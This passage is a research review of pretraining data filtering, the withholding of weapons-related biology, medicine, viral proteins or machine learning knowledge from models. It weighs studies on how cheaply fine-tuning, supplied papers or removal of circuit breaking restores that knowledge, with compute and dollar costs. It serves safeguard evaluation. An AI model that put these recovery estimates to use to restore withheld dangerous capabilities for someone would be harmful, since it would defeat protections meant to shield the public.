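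EleutherAI concedes that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the hardware, code and expertise to run thousands, and Maiwald and colleagues put the price of such a run below $100. EleutherAI places more hope in good data being hard to find, and notes that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That hope is reasonable for bioweapons but weak for machine learning, because researchers have already sorted the field's public papers by topic, citation count and conference.

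### Higher scores without new facts

Part of the improvement on these tests may not come from knowledge. In another experiment, EleutherAI altered the model's internal activity while it answered, without changing its weights. EleutherAI searched for one fixed set of changes, applied at five layers, that made the model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then used the same changes on the rest of the benchmark.

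This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed on cloze questions. Thirty-two questions can't contain the answers to hundreds of others, so the changes either uncovered knowledge the model already had or made it better at taking multiple-choice exams. Uncovered knowledge should have helped on cloze questions too, so EleutherAI suspects the second explanation, which seems right.

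A failed experiment is a similar reason for caution. To strengthen the filter, the researchers tried teaching models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers with corrupted facts, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. One version replaced the technical content with garbled high-school material about organelles. This often raised the filtered models' scores, even though the false text shouldn't have taught them the right answers. The researchers speculate that biology-like text made the models more attuned to the subject and let them exploit patterns in the questions.

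If false papers can raise the score, some of the gain from real papers may have the same cause, and the filtered models may have recovered fewer facts than their scores suggest. An exam on machine learning would have the same problem. A filtered model retrained on a few thousand abstracts could score well by learning which answers sound like machine learning, while knowing little about it.

### Putting the missing papers in the prompt

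Retraining may not be necessary if the prompt contains the relevant information. EleutherAI wrote 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of one biology paper, and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract but almost as well as the unfiltered model when they had it.

Circuit breaking did stop the model from using the abstract, because it scrambles the model's representation of virology. But anyone with the weights can remove that protection by fine-tuning. Every combination of filtering and circuit breaking that EleutherAI tested failed when EleutherAI both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

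A third party can therefore make up for some of the missing knowledge by giving the model papers to read. The WMDP papers average about 6,200 tokens each, so 20 of them come to roughly 125,000 tokens, which many current models can read at once. By the usual rule of thumb, reading that much takes a 6.9-billion-parameter model about 0.002 exaFLOP, against about 12 for the retraining run. Long prompts use more compute than the rule implies, but a user would still have to ask thousands of questions before retraining took less compute. The user doesn't need to know how to train a model, and may not even have to choose the papers, because many AI agents already come with a search tool.

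EleutherAI plays down this risk for biology, arguing that a person with a search tool could look up the information directly and would gain little from the model. That argument is weaker for AI research, where the model adds labour. Hundreds of copies can work at once, each reading papers, writing code, running experiments and trying again.

Still, the open-book test was easy. The researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could trivially answer with the abstract at hand, and they always supplied the right abstract. In research, someone whose training run has collapsed has to work out what kind of problem it is before knowing what to look up, and a model that has never encountered the idea of a learning rate may not know what to search for. The *Deep Ignorance* models also trained on passages of only 2,048 tokens, too short for a typical full paper, so the experiment doesn't show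 whether a filtered model can combine 20 papers into a plan. A much stronger model might be able to do this easily.

### What carries over to AI research

*Deep Ignorance* tested models of only one size, and they were not very capable. EleutherAI stopped training once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test, while other open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters scored between 61% and 72%. A filtered version of one of those stronger models would probably have more lost ability to recover. The models in the study also had no instruction tuning or practice with tools, so researchers could not have tested them on running experiments, even in biology.

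The researchers suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. They contrast this with tendencies such as writing toxic text, which need no particular facts. They tested another group's 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found it only slightly harder than an unfiltered model to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests.

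AI research ability doesn't fit neatly into either category. Part of it is knowing the results of particular experiments. These are precise and may appear in only a few documents, so *Deep Ignorance* is a fair guide to what it takes to restore that knowledge. Debugging and experiment planning draw on many documents, but they aren't tendencies.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a more recent retraining run than *Deep Ignorance*, with more total tokens but far less domain text. The researchers filtered the programming language Rust out of the training data for a 7-billion-parameter model, then continued training it on 500 million tokens of the unfiltered mixture. Before this additional training, 17.6% of the filtered model's Rust programs compiled, compared with 44.7% for an unfiltered model. Afterward, the figures were 37.4% and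 41.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

Before the additional training, the filtered model had trained on about 259,000 tokens of Rust that slipped through the filter, as much as 117 million tokens of the unfiltered mixture contain. At that rate, the 500 million additional tokens included only about 1.1 million tokens of Rust. The biology models trained on more than 250 times as much text on their missing subject and were still behind. Rust probably needed less text because a model that can already write other programming languages has most of the knowledge Rust requires, while general knowledge of biology isn't enough to determine which mutations appeared in a particular flu experiment.

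The two runs aren't directly comparable. The Rust researchers resumed an unfinished pretraining run at its original learning rate, using the optimiser's saved state (the running averages that guide each update), which developers often don't release with the weights. Getting a program to compile is also much easier than getting it to do something useful, and falls far short of designing an experiment. But it does test whether the model can perform a task, and most of the gap on that test closed after training on about as much Rust as the text of 180 biology papers.

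## Experiments comparing filtering methods and model sizes

*Deep Ignorance* tested one size of model, and its filters could only keep or discard whole documents. Three studies from 2026 varied both the filtering method and the model's size, using smaller models that take little enough compute to train many times. In some of their experiments, very little fine-tuning restored the filtered ability. In the most extreme case, a filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of 16 scientific papers. EleutherAI's filtered models were still behind after 305 million tokens.

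### Filtering words instead of documents

Document filters work poorly on text that mixes subjects. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that trained on English documents but picked up some basic French because a few of the documents quoted French phrases. Medical text is similarly scattered. Only about 23% of the educational web pages Rathi and Radford used for training contained no medical tokens, and about half the tokens in the pages classed as medical were about something else. A document filter therefore misses some medical text and discards a lot of text that isn't medical.

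Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. To get labelled examples, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce these labels across the whole dataset, and tried two ways of filtering, loss masking and token removal. Loss masking leaves the medical words in the model's input, but the model's predictions of those words don't count towards the training loss. Token removal also replaces the words in the input with a placeholder.

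The experiments used models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and aimed to filter medicine out of their training data while preserving biology. For the same drop in medical performance, token filtering reduced biology performance less than document filtering did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, and they answered common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Their exam scores in subjects other than medicine and biology didn't fall.

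Token filtering would suit some machine learning material well. If a genetics paper contains one paragraph on a neural network that its researchers trained, a token filter could remove that paragraph and keep the genetics. Token filtering would be harder to apply to code. If a filter hides the lines that define a training loop, the remaining program doesn't run, and the model learns from broken programs.

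### What the 7,000-fold figure measures

At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal caused what Rathi and Radford call a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medicine, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. It would be easy to take this for the cost of restoring the knowledge, but it measures something else. If a filtered model takes compute C_f to train, and an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on medical text after compute C_b, then

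slowdown = C_f ÷ C_b.

By the usual rule of thumb, training the 1.8-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 400 exaFLOP, or eleven days on a single GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. Dividing by 7,000 gives about 0.06 exaFLOP, which is less than two and a half minutes on the same GPU. So the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered one that had trained for two and a half minutes. (Even the smallest model in the main series would have used more compute than that, so the exact figure seems to depend on extending the trend beyond the models they trained.)

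The slowdown reflects how little the model learned about medicine from the filtered run for the compute spent, not how much compute it takes to restore that knowledge. Anyone could train a new, unfiltered model with 400 exaFLOP, and fine-tuning the filtered one takes far less.

In a separate experiment, Rathi and Radford measured recovery by fine-tuning each model on biomedical papers from PubMed until its loss on medical text matched the unfiltered model's, using whichever learning rate got there fastest. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking took 3 times as many, and token removal took 13 times as many. Token removal therefore took about nine times as many tokens to undo as document filtering, although the slowdown figures for the two methods differ by a factor of more than 200.

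For every kind of filtering, the slowdown on medicine grew with model size, but the retraining needed for recovery shrank as a share of pretraining compute. That share shrank fastest for RMU, so filtering compared more favorably with RMU as models grew.

Filtering also has to begin early. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40% of the way through pretraining, it was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. They infer that a developer could train the withheld material back into a private copy fairly efficiently, though they think this would still be expensive for an adversary. For medicine or weapons, the developer might have an advantage because it already has the removed text, but that advantage would be small for machine learning.

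### Modules that a developer can delete

A developer might want AI research ability in the copy it uses internally but not in the one it publishes. Ordinary filtering requires two training runs for this. Roland and colleagues developed a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) that produces both versions in one run. It adds several small modules of weights to every layer of the model, one for each subject the developer may want to withhold. When the training text is about virology, the training procedure switches on the virology module, which learns from the text, and leaves the other modules off. Ordinary text trains the shared weights. The developer can later remove much of the model's knowledge of a subject by deleting its module.

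*An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic's plain-language summary of the work, describes the shared weights as temporarily frozen while a module learns. In the main experiments, the procedure froze them only about half the time. In a small test where Roland and colleagues always froze them, the separation was cleaner, but the model was worse at the subjects it was supposed to keep.

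The main test used models with 800 million parameters. They were trained on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp. The researchers chose Lisp, which is rare compared with the languages in the general data, to represent the specialised code inside a company. Deleting a module removed a subject about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data.

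To see whether the knowledge would return, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from each missing subject, about 0.5 million tokens per subject, or 1.3% of what the unfiltered model had read on it. They allowed up to 200 passes over the sample and kept the version with the lowest loss on other text from the same subject. An unlearning method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about a subject lost most of its effect after fine-tuning, while filtering and GRAM kept much more of theirs.

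The score for this test averages over the missing subjects, so it could combine a large recovery in Lisp with a small one in virology. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, fine-tuning on 128 short passages per missing topic raised the compute ratio from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtered models and from 0.84 to 0.98 for unlearned ones. A ratio of 1 means the model is level with the unfiltered one.

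For comparison with GRAM, Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of four subjects on that subject's 40 million tokens, mixed with general text. In effect, they restored a filtered model four times, each time with all the missing text. All four subjects, including Lisp, returned to roughly the unfiltered model's level. Virology, for example, reached a compute ratio of about 0.95. The researchers sampled the Lisp data twice as often as the data for the other subjects, even though the model already knew other programming languages.

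If the virology adapter was trained on 40 million tokens of virology and an equal amount of general text, the rule of thumb gives about 0.4 exaFLOP, or half a percent of the compute used for pretraining. Training on the small sample could have used slightly more compute, since 200 passes over 0.5 million tokens come to about 100 million tokens. It still restored less, so repeating the same text was evidently less effective than training on new text.

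Restoring several subjects at once was harder because the adapters interfered with each other when the researchers switched them all on. GRAM's modules, by contrast, worked well in combination. Training one adapter on both papers and code would probably restore AI research ability better than training a separate adapter on each and adding them together.

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As models grew, filtering left them further behind on the missing subjects, and fine-tuning on the small sample closed less of the gap. The researchers suspect that small models learn mostly general language patterns, which they can get from the retained data, while larger ones also learn facts specific to the subject.

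The sample stayed at 0.5 million tokens while the training data grew. It equaled over a fifth of the unfiltered model's training text on the subject for the smallest model, and about a five-hundredth for the largest. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that the same small attack recovers less in a larger model. Anthropic concludes more broadly that getting around the protection became relatively more difficult and expensive with scale, but measuring the expense would require increasing the sample until the larger models recovered as much as the smaller ones.

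GRAM's one clear advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. In a test with 400-million-parameter models, the researchers removed half the subject labels, so the filter let unlabelled specialist text through as general text. The filtered model then reached a compute ratio of 0.85 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, compared with 0.60 for GRAM with the modules deleted. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. This could help with machine learning, which is hard to separate from statistics and ordinary programming.

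### Training the model to get worse at a subject

The method in *DETER* uses some of the filtered documents, which normally play no further part in training, to make the model worse at the filtered subject. A classifier ranks every document by how medical it is, and the researchers remove the highest-ranked ones until they have taken out 20% of all tokens. They keep the most clearly medical of these, amounting to 5% of the original tokens, as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they run one suppression step, which adjusts the weights to *raise* the model's loss on a batch of negative examples. The suppression steps use three to five times the normal learning rate.

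This adds only about 2% to the training compute, but it needs roughly a third to a half more memory because the suppression steps keep their own optimiser state. When a 113-million-parameter model shared one state instead, its loss on medicine was 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 when the states were separate. Sharing the state also severely damaged its performance on biology. Yet the two models took about the same amount of retraining to restore their ability in medicine, so a model's loss before fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much retraining it will need.

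The researchers trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters and compared the suppression method with three alternatives. The table gives the results for the largest models. Every column except the last shows the difference in loss from the unfiltered model, so higher numbers mean worse performance. For exam subjects, the loss measures how well a model predicts the correct answer to a question without seeing any answer choices.

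| Method | General text | General exam subjects | Biology exams | Medical questions | PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Suppression during pretraining | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

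Suppression raised the recovery cost about twentyfold over document filtering. It hardly affected the model's loss on general text, but its harm is more visible in the exam results. A loss increase of 0.16 there means the model gives each token of a correct answer about 15% less probability, on a geometric average, than the unfiltered model. In biology, the subject closest to medicine, the reduction is about 45%, though filtering alone accounts for most of that. A developer withholding machine learning knowledge would find it much harder to accept similar damage to programming.

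*DETER* applies RMU to a model trained on data that was already filtered, so fine-tuning has to undo RMU's scrambling as well as teach the missing material. Undoing the scrambling takes only 50,000 more tokens of fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford found RMU easier to undo than document filtering, but they used it as an alternative to filtering, on a model that presumably still had the knowledge. This difference explains the apparent contradiction between their finding and RMU's position in the table.

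The two studies' results also differ on how much token filtering helps. Compared with document filtering, it multiplied the recovery cost by about nine in Rathi and Radford's largest models and by about two in the *DETER* experiments. This may be partly because *DETER* used a stricter document filter. That filter caught 99% of medical documents in a labelled test set, but more than half of what it removed was not medical. Rathi and Radford used a threshold that balanced missed medical documents against wrongly removed ones. This presumably let more medical documents through and made it easier for token filtering to outperform their document filter.

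The gap between suppression and filtering grew with model size. Undoing suppression took 0.39 million fine-tuning tokens at 113 million parameters and 2.09 million at 1.03 billion. Undoing document filtering alone took slightly fewer tokens in the larger model, falling from 0.13 million to 0.10 million. Because the larger model had trained on nine times as much text, the tokens needed to undo filtering fell about twelvefold as a share of pretraining.

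All of these fine-tuning runs use a negligible amount of compute in absolute terms. Training the largest model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 0.013 exaFLOP, or half a minute on one GPU at the speed assumed above. Restoring the ordinary filtered model takes less than two seconds. Doing this well requires some skill, but searching for good settings takes only minutes of computing. The researchers tried several learning rates for each model and used the same optimiser as in pretraining, and found that a more common optimiser was slower against these models.

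### Matching text loss without matching knowledge

The last column of the table shows how long each model took to match the unfiltered model at predicting medical papers. *DETER* also reports how well some of the models could answer medical questions at that point, and those results are quite different.

After fine-tuning on 0.12 million tokens, the filtered model with 521 million parameters matched the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text, which the experiment counted as full recovery. However, it had become slightly worse at answering medical questions. Its loss on the answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning and 1.54 above it afterwards. On average, the fine-tuned model assigned each token of a correct answer only about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model did.

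This is less surprising given how little training the model needed. Each update used 40,960 tokens, so it reached the target after about three updates. Filtering had also raised its loss on PubMed text by only 0.23, so it didn't have much to recover. A model can get better at predicting medical papers without learning any medicine, by picking up features of their style such as structured abstracts, confidence intervals and dense citations. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages and hadn't adapted to journal articles either, so fine-tuning gave the filtered model an advantage in style that could offset its missing knowledge. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but the model probably couldn't have learned much medicine in three updates.

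The suppressed model had the same problem, with a larger gap. At 521 million parameters, it needed 1.58 million tokens of retraining to match the unfiltered model on PubMed text. Its loss on medical questions fell from 5.33 above the unfiltered model's to 2.32 above, which still left it further behind than the filtered model. The extra retraining undid much of the damage from suppression but did not teach the model the medicine it had never read.

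Fine-tuning also weakened the models' other skills. By the time the suppressed model reached the target, its disadvantage had grown from 0.28 to 0.71 on general exam subjects and from 0.80 to 1.18 on biology. The filtered model lost less because it trained for a much shorter time. Someone restoring AI research ability would probably mix in general text to preserve the model's other skills, as Roland and colleagues did with their adapters, but this adds to the number of training tokens.

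### From 100,000 tokens to 300 million

The figures from the tests differ by a factor of about 3,000, mostly because the tests required the model to do different things.

| | *DETER*, document filtering | Roland and colleagues, filtering | *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.03 billion | 800 million | 6.9 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | about 21 billion | about 16 billion | 550 billion |
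| Missing subject | Medicine | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | Biology related to weapons |
| Retraining text | PubMed papers | Small sample from each subject | Papers behind the exam questions |
| Tokens | 0.10 million | 0.5 million, up to 200 passes | 305 million, in two passes |
| Measure | Loss on other PubMed papers | Loss on other text from the subject | Exam scores |
| Result | Level with unfiltered model | Partial recovery | Still behind |

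The choice of measure probably matters most. Training on 0.10 million tokens was enough to reach equal loss on medical papers, but the results at 521 million parameters show that a model can reach that point without getting any better at medical questions. If the researchers had required equal performance on the questions, the model would have needed more tokens, though the published figures don't show how many more. EleutherAI used exam questions throughout and required its filtered models to match an unfiltered model that had received the same extra training.

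The two numbers also come from different stopping rules. In *DETER*, the count stops as soon as the model's loss crosses the target, so dividing EleutherAI's figure by *DETER*'s compares a training budget with the measured amount of training needed to reach a target.

Matching the unfiltered model's loss isn't always so easy, however. Roland and colleagues also measured loss, and fine-tuning on 0.5 million tokens closed only part of the gap. Their unfiltered model had been trained on 40 million tokens on each subject from the same sources as the test text, so it had learned both the style and the content. The filtered model had also been trained on ordinary scientific papers in the same format, so it had less to gain from learning that format. Equal loss is much better evidence of equal knowledge when both models are equally familiar with the kind of text in the test.

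In *DETER*, the figure for document filtering barely changed as the models grew ninefold, so there is no trend with model size that would explain an increase from 0.10 million tokens to hundreds of millions at 6.9 billion parameters. But EleutherAI's models were trained on about 80 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in the other two studies. Its unfiltered model therefore had more opportunity to learn obscure facts, which would leave a filtered model with more to make up. Model size does affect compute directly, since each token takes almost seven times as much to process in the larger model.

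Filter strictness can't explain the gap either. On labelled test sets, the document filter in *DETER* caught about the same share of relevant documents as EleutherAI's keyword filter and was wrong about as often. Even the much finer token filters raised the recovery cost only about two to nine times over document filtering, which is much less than expected if strictness were the main cause.

The retraining data favored *DETER* in some ways and EleutherAI's experiment in others. In *DETER*, the fine-tuning text and the test text came from the same collection, so learning the style of one helped the model with the other. EleutherAI's fine-tuning papers contained the facts behind the exam questions, but the model had to extract those facts from long articles and apply them in a different format. Much of the text in the papers would have been irrelevant to any question.

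The fine-tuning settings may have widened the gap further, since EleutherAI's learning rate was 1/25 of the rate that worked fastest for Rathi and Radford's largest model. Larger models usually need lower rates, though, so the comparison isn't exact.

A test on machine learning would probably resemble the one by Roland and colleagues more than the one in *DETER*. A developer that withheld machine learning papers would most likely keep papers in physics and mathematics, which share their layout, notation and way of arguing. The filtered model would already have learned the style of technical papers, so fine-tuning couldn't close the gap in loss by teaching style alone. In Roland and colleagues' experiment, half a million tokens on a subject were too few to close the gap, and 40 million were about enough. But their unfiltered model had itself trained on only 40 million tokens per subject, and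 an unfiltered frontier model has trained on far more about machine learning.

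## Protein models: filtered data restored, with a price

The experiments on language models measured recovery in tokens or compute. Maiwald and colleagues also give a price in dollars, in a study the UK AI Security Institute published in October 2026. They filtered viral proteins out of the training data for a series of protein language models, then retrained the models on those proteins. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, matched its unfiltered counterpart after $47 to $79 of GPU time.

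### The experiment

A protein is a chain of amino acids. A protein language model processes the chain much as an ordinary language model processes text, with one token for each amino acid, and learns by predicting hidden amino acids. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a popular family of protein language models. They trained each one on about 315 billion tokens from a public database of nearly 50 million sequences.

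At each size, one model was trained on the full database and others on filtered versions. The strictest filter removed 4.8% of the database: all viral proteins and the non-viral proteins closely related to them. A narrower filter removed only the viral proteins, which made up 0.9%. With the strictest filter, loss on viral proteins rose by less than 0.01 in the smallest model, 0.16 at 650 million parameters and 0.26 at 3 billion. Loss on other proteins hardly changed at any size.

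They also tested how well the models predict the effects of mutations, scoring each model by how closely its ranking of mutations matched laboratory measurements. Filtering clearly lowered the scores only in the two largest models.

The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences for 5,000 steps, or 1.31 billion tokens. They checked most models every 500 steps and counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The unfiltered model got no extra training, so the target was the ability the filter had withheld. In *Deep Ignorance*, it was unclear whether the filtered models had reached that target. The strictest filter had removed 2.36 million sequences, so the models trained with it recovered after training on less than a fifth of what they had missed.

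### What recovery cost

Maiwald and colleagues extend the usual 6 × N × D rule with a term for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others:

(6N + 12Lsd) × D,

where L is the number of layers, s the maximum sequence length and d the width of the model. They assume that an H100, a common data-centre GPU, runs at 34% of its peak speed and rents for $4 an hour. The table gives their compute figures for the strictest filter. The token counts and the prices of the smaller models follow from the same assumptions.

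| Parameters | Tokens needed to match the unfiltered loss | Share of pretraining tokens | ExaFLOP | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.13 billion | under 0.05% | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% | 14–24 | $47–79 |

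At 3 billion parameters, this comes to 12 to 20 hours on one GPU. Pretraining the same model would cost about $19,000 at the same rates. The mutation test took less retraining, with 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOP ($16 to $23) for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.6 to 1.2 exaFLOP for the 650-million-parameter model.

The loss figures are for one group of viral proteins that recovered slowly. At 650 million parameters, another group needed only 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOP, and two more had recovered by the first check. One of those two had by far the largest rise in loss, 0.36 under the narrower filter compared with 0.03 for the slow group, so the size of the gap was a poor guide to the compute needed to close it. A single family makes up most of that group, and training on each example probably helped the model a lot with the others. Machine learning may have a similar split between standard training code,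 which thousands of repositories repeat with small changes, and the scattered findings of individual papers.

By the time the 650-million-parameter models had recovered, retraining had raised their loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026. This was a larger change than filtering had caused, but it means the models gave each correct amino acid at most about 2.6% less probability. The retraining used only viral proteins, and mixing in other proteins might have reduced the damage.

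In *DETER*, a filtered model could match the unfiltered one's loss and still be worse at answering questions. Recovery seems to have been more thorough in the protein model. Maiwald and colleagues trained the unfiltered, filtered and recovered versions of the 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of mutations. On viral proteins outside that training set, the recovered model's correlation with the measurements ended within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's, while the filtered model's was still 0.063 lower. Recovery was less even across individual tests. At the end of retraining, the recovered model still scored more than 0.05 below the unfiltered model on up to two of 45 mutation tests, and 0.136 below it on the worst.

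The price covers only the GPU time of a successful run, not labour or failed attempts. Maiwald and colleagues also leave out the cost of finding and preparing the sequences. They consider this reasonable for proteins, because most of the data is public, but warn that it may not be for other subjects. On the other hand, the compute formula overcounts attention, and someone who tuned the retraining recipe could probably pay less, since the researchers tried only one, with the same learning rate at every size.

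For comparison, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of EleutherAI's retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, at $5 an hour for a faster GPU. After that run's 305 million tokens, the filtered biology models were still behind. The 3-billion-parameter protein model was also behind at 393 million tokens, but it had recovered by 1.31 billion. EleutherAI's models might also have caught up with more training, although a protein model's progress is weak evidence about a model trained on prose.

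### Does the share of retraining grow with model size?

Maiwald and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens, so they conclude that the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery grows with model size. They say this contradicts Rathi and Radford, who found that the share shrank as models grew in their medical filtering experiments. But the results are compatible because the two studies set their pretraining budgets differently.

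If a model with N parameters needs R(N) tokens to recover and trained on D(N) tokens in the first place, then

share = R(N) ÷ D(N).

Maiwald and colleagues kept D fixed, so the share rises whenever R does. Rathi and Radford increased D in proportion to N, as developers usually do to get the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Their largest model was about 30 times the size of their smallest and trained on about 30 times as many tokens. Even if R had grown twentyfold, the share would have fallen by a third. They report R only as a share of pretraining, so their result doesn't show whether larger models needed more tokens or fewer.

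The protein results fit this explanation. From 150 million to 650 million parameters, the model grew by a factor of 4.3, while the tokens needed for recovery rose by a factor of 2.3 to 4. If the researchers had also increased the pretraining budget 4.3-fold, the same token counts would have been a slightly smaller share of that budget for the larger model. This conversion is rough, because the amount of loss to recover also depends on the length of pretraining. In the 650-million-parameter model, the extra loss from the strictest filter grew from 0.058 after 25,000 steps to 0.147 after 150,000.

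The number of tokens doesn't clearly grow between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the compute range at 3 billion, 14 to 24 exaFLOP, doesn't overlap with the range at 650 million, 4.1 to 4.6. But the larger model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token. Dividing its range by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9, which contains the smaller model's entire range.

The range is so wide because the researchers scored the largest model's loss only four times during retraining. Its loss had not recovered after 3,000 steps but had after 5,000, while the 650-million-parameter model's recovered between 3,500 and 4,000. The larger model could have needed anywhere from a quarter fewer tokens to 43% more than the smaller one. Even a 43% rise would be much slower than the rise between 150 million and 650 million parameters.

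On the mutation test, larger models did need more tokens to recover. The 650-million-parameter model recovered within 131 to 262 million tokens, and the 3-billion-parameter model within 262 to 393 million. Maiwald and colleagues explain that larger models learn more from each retraining step but have a larger gap to close, which outweighs the faster learning. Their mutation results support this up to 3 billion parameters, but their loss results support it only up to 650 million. They trained each model once, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

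For someone paying for the retraining, the total compute matters more than the share. In these experiments, the total rises with model size whether or not the number of tokens does, because each token takes more compute in a larger model. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But larger models are also more expensive to pretrain and run, and anyone equipped to use a much larger one has a bigger budget than someone working with 3 billion parameters.

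### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Developers have already released biological models trained on filtered data. The Arc Institute's *Evo 2* retrospective describes Evo 2, a DNA model, as the largest fully open biological AI model at its release in February 2025. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs, the letters of the genetic code. The developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a journal commentary, notes that this weakened the model's performance on human viruses. The developers of the protein model ESM3-open also removed viral sequences and others on an official list of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

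In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on some of the material that had been filtered out of its training data. They used 110 viral genomes from public sources and four H100s, but don't report how long the run took or what it cost. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. DNA has four letters, so a model that gives each letter equal probability has a perplexity of 4.

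On the genomes used for retraining, median perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16. On 12 held-back genomes it fell only from 3.83 to 3.55, so much of the larger drop was probably memorisation. Retraining instead on viruses that infect bacteria, which the original training data had included, brought perplexity on the held-back genomes to 3.73, which was not a statistically significant difference from 3.55. Black and colleagues had cut the length of text the model could read from a million tokens to 4,096 to save compute. They suspect that this damaged the model, so part of the improvement may have come from repairing that damage.

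The retrained model also did slightly better than the original on a prediction task about a virus that appeared in none of its training data. It scored 0.59, while the original did no better than guessing, which scores 0.5. A specialised tool scored 0.8.

Black and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can circumvent the filter. Their results show that a little ability returned, at least on the prediction task, but not how much of the loss this recovered, because nobody has trained an Evo 2 that is identical except for the filtering. If such a model had a perplexity of 3.5 on the held-back genomes, fine-tuning would have closed most of the gap, but if it had 2.5, about a fifth. Maiwald and colleagues also note the missing comparison, and their own experiment includes one for ESM-2.

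*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) does report GPU time for retraining the same version of Evo 2. A run of 50 steps took 0.72 H100-hours and a run of 2,000 steps took 28.9, or about $3 and $116 at the rate Maiwald and colleagues use. The runs improved the model, but Wei and colleagues also had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so full recovery could cost more or less than these runs. Neither group retrained ESM3-open.

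### How far the comparison with AI research goes

The protein experiments resemble the case of AI research in that anyone can download the weights and most of the filtered data is public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that under these conditions filtering slows or deters people but does not stop them. It also lists language models among the tools that can help remove such safeguards. Such help would reduce the labour cost that Maiwald and colleagues leave out, for machine learning as much as for biology.

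The protein data is easier to use, though. The protein database labels each sequence with the organism it came from, so a fine-tuner can select the missing sequences with little more than a search. Machine learning papers are also sorted by field, but useful code and forum discussions are scattered across the web among a lot of poor or repetitive material, and a fine-tuner would have to pick them out.

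Restoring AI research ability could also take much more text. If viral sequences are of average length, the unfiltered protein models trained on about 2.8 billion tokens of them, and the filtered 3-billion-parameter model recovered after training on 28% to 47% of that number. A frontier model probably trains on far more than 2.8 billion tokens of machine learning text, so training on a similar proportion would cost much more.

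Maiwald and colleagues restored part of the filtered 3-billion-parameter model's missing ability by training it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone. Its average score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score, although an unfiltered model given the same training still scored much higher. On a separate set of viral tests, the training closed only 33% of the gap. AI research ability should be easier to recover, because machine learning overlaps more with subjects a developer would keep, such as programming and statistics, than viral proteins do with other proteins.

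The comparison is weakest on the ability being restored. A protein model learns to predict amino acids, and its mutation scores come directly from those predictions. A mutation ranks low if the model assigns the new amino acid a low probability at that position, so better prediction improves performance on the task fairly directly. Predicting machine learning papers well is much further from being able to do research. The $47 to $79 covered training on finished sequences, which supply the right answer for every hidden token, and no public database holds the equivalent for research decisions.

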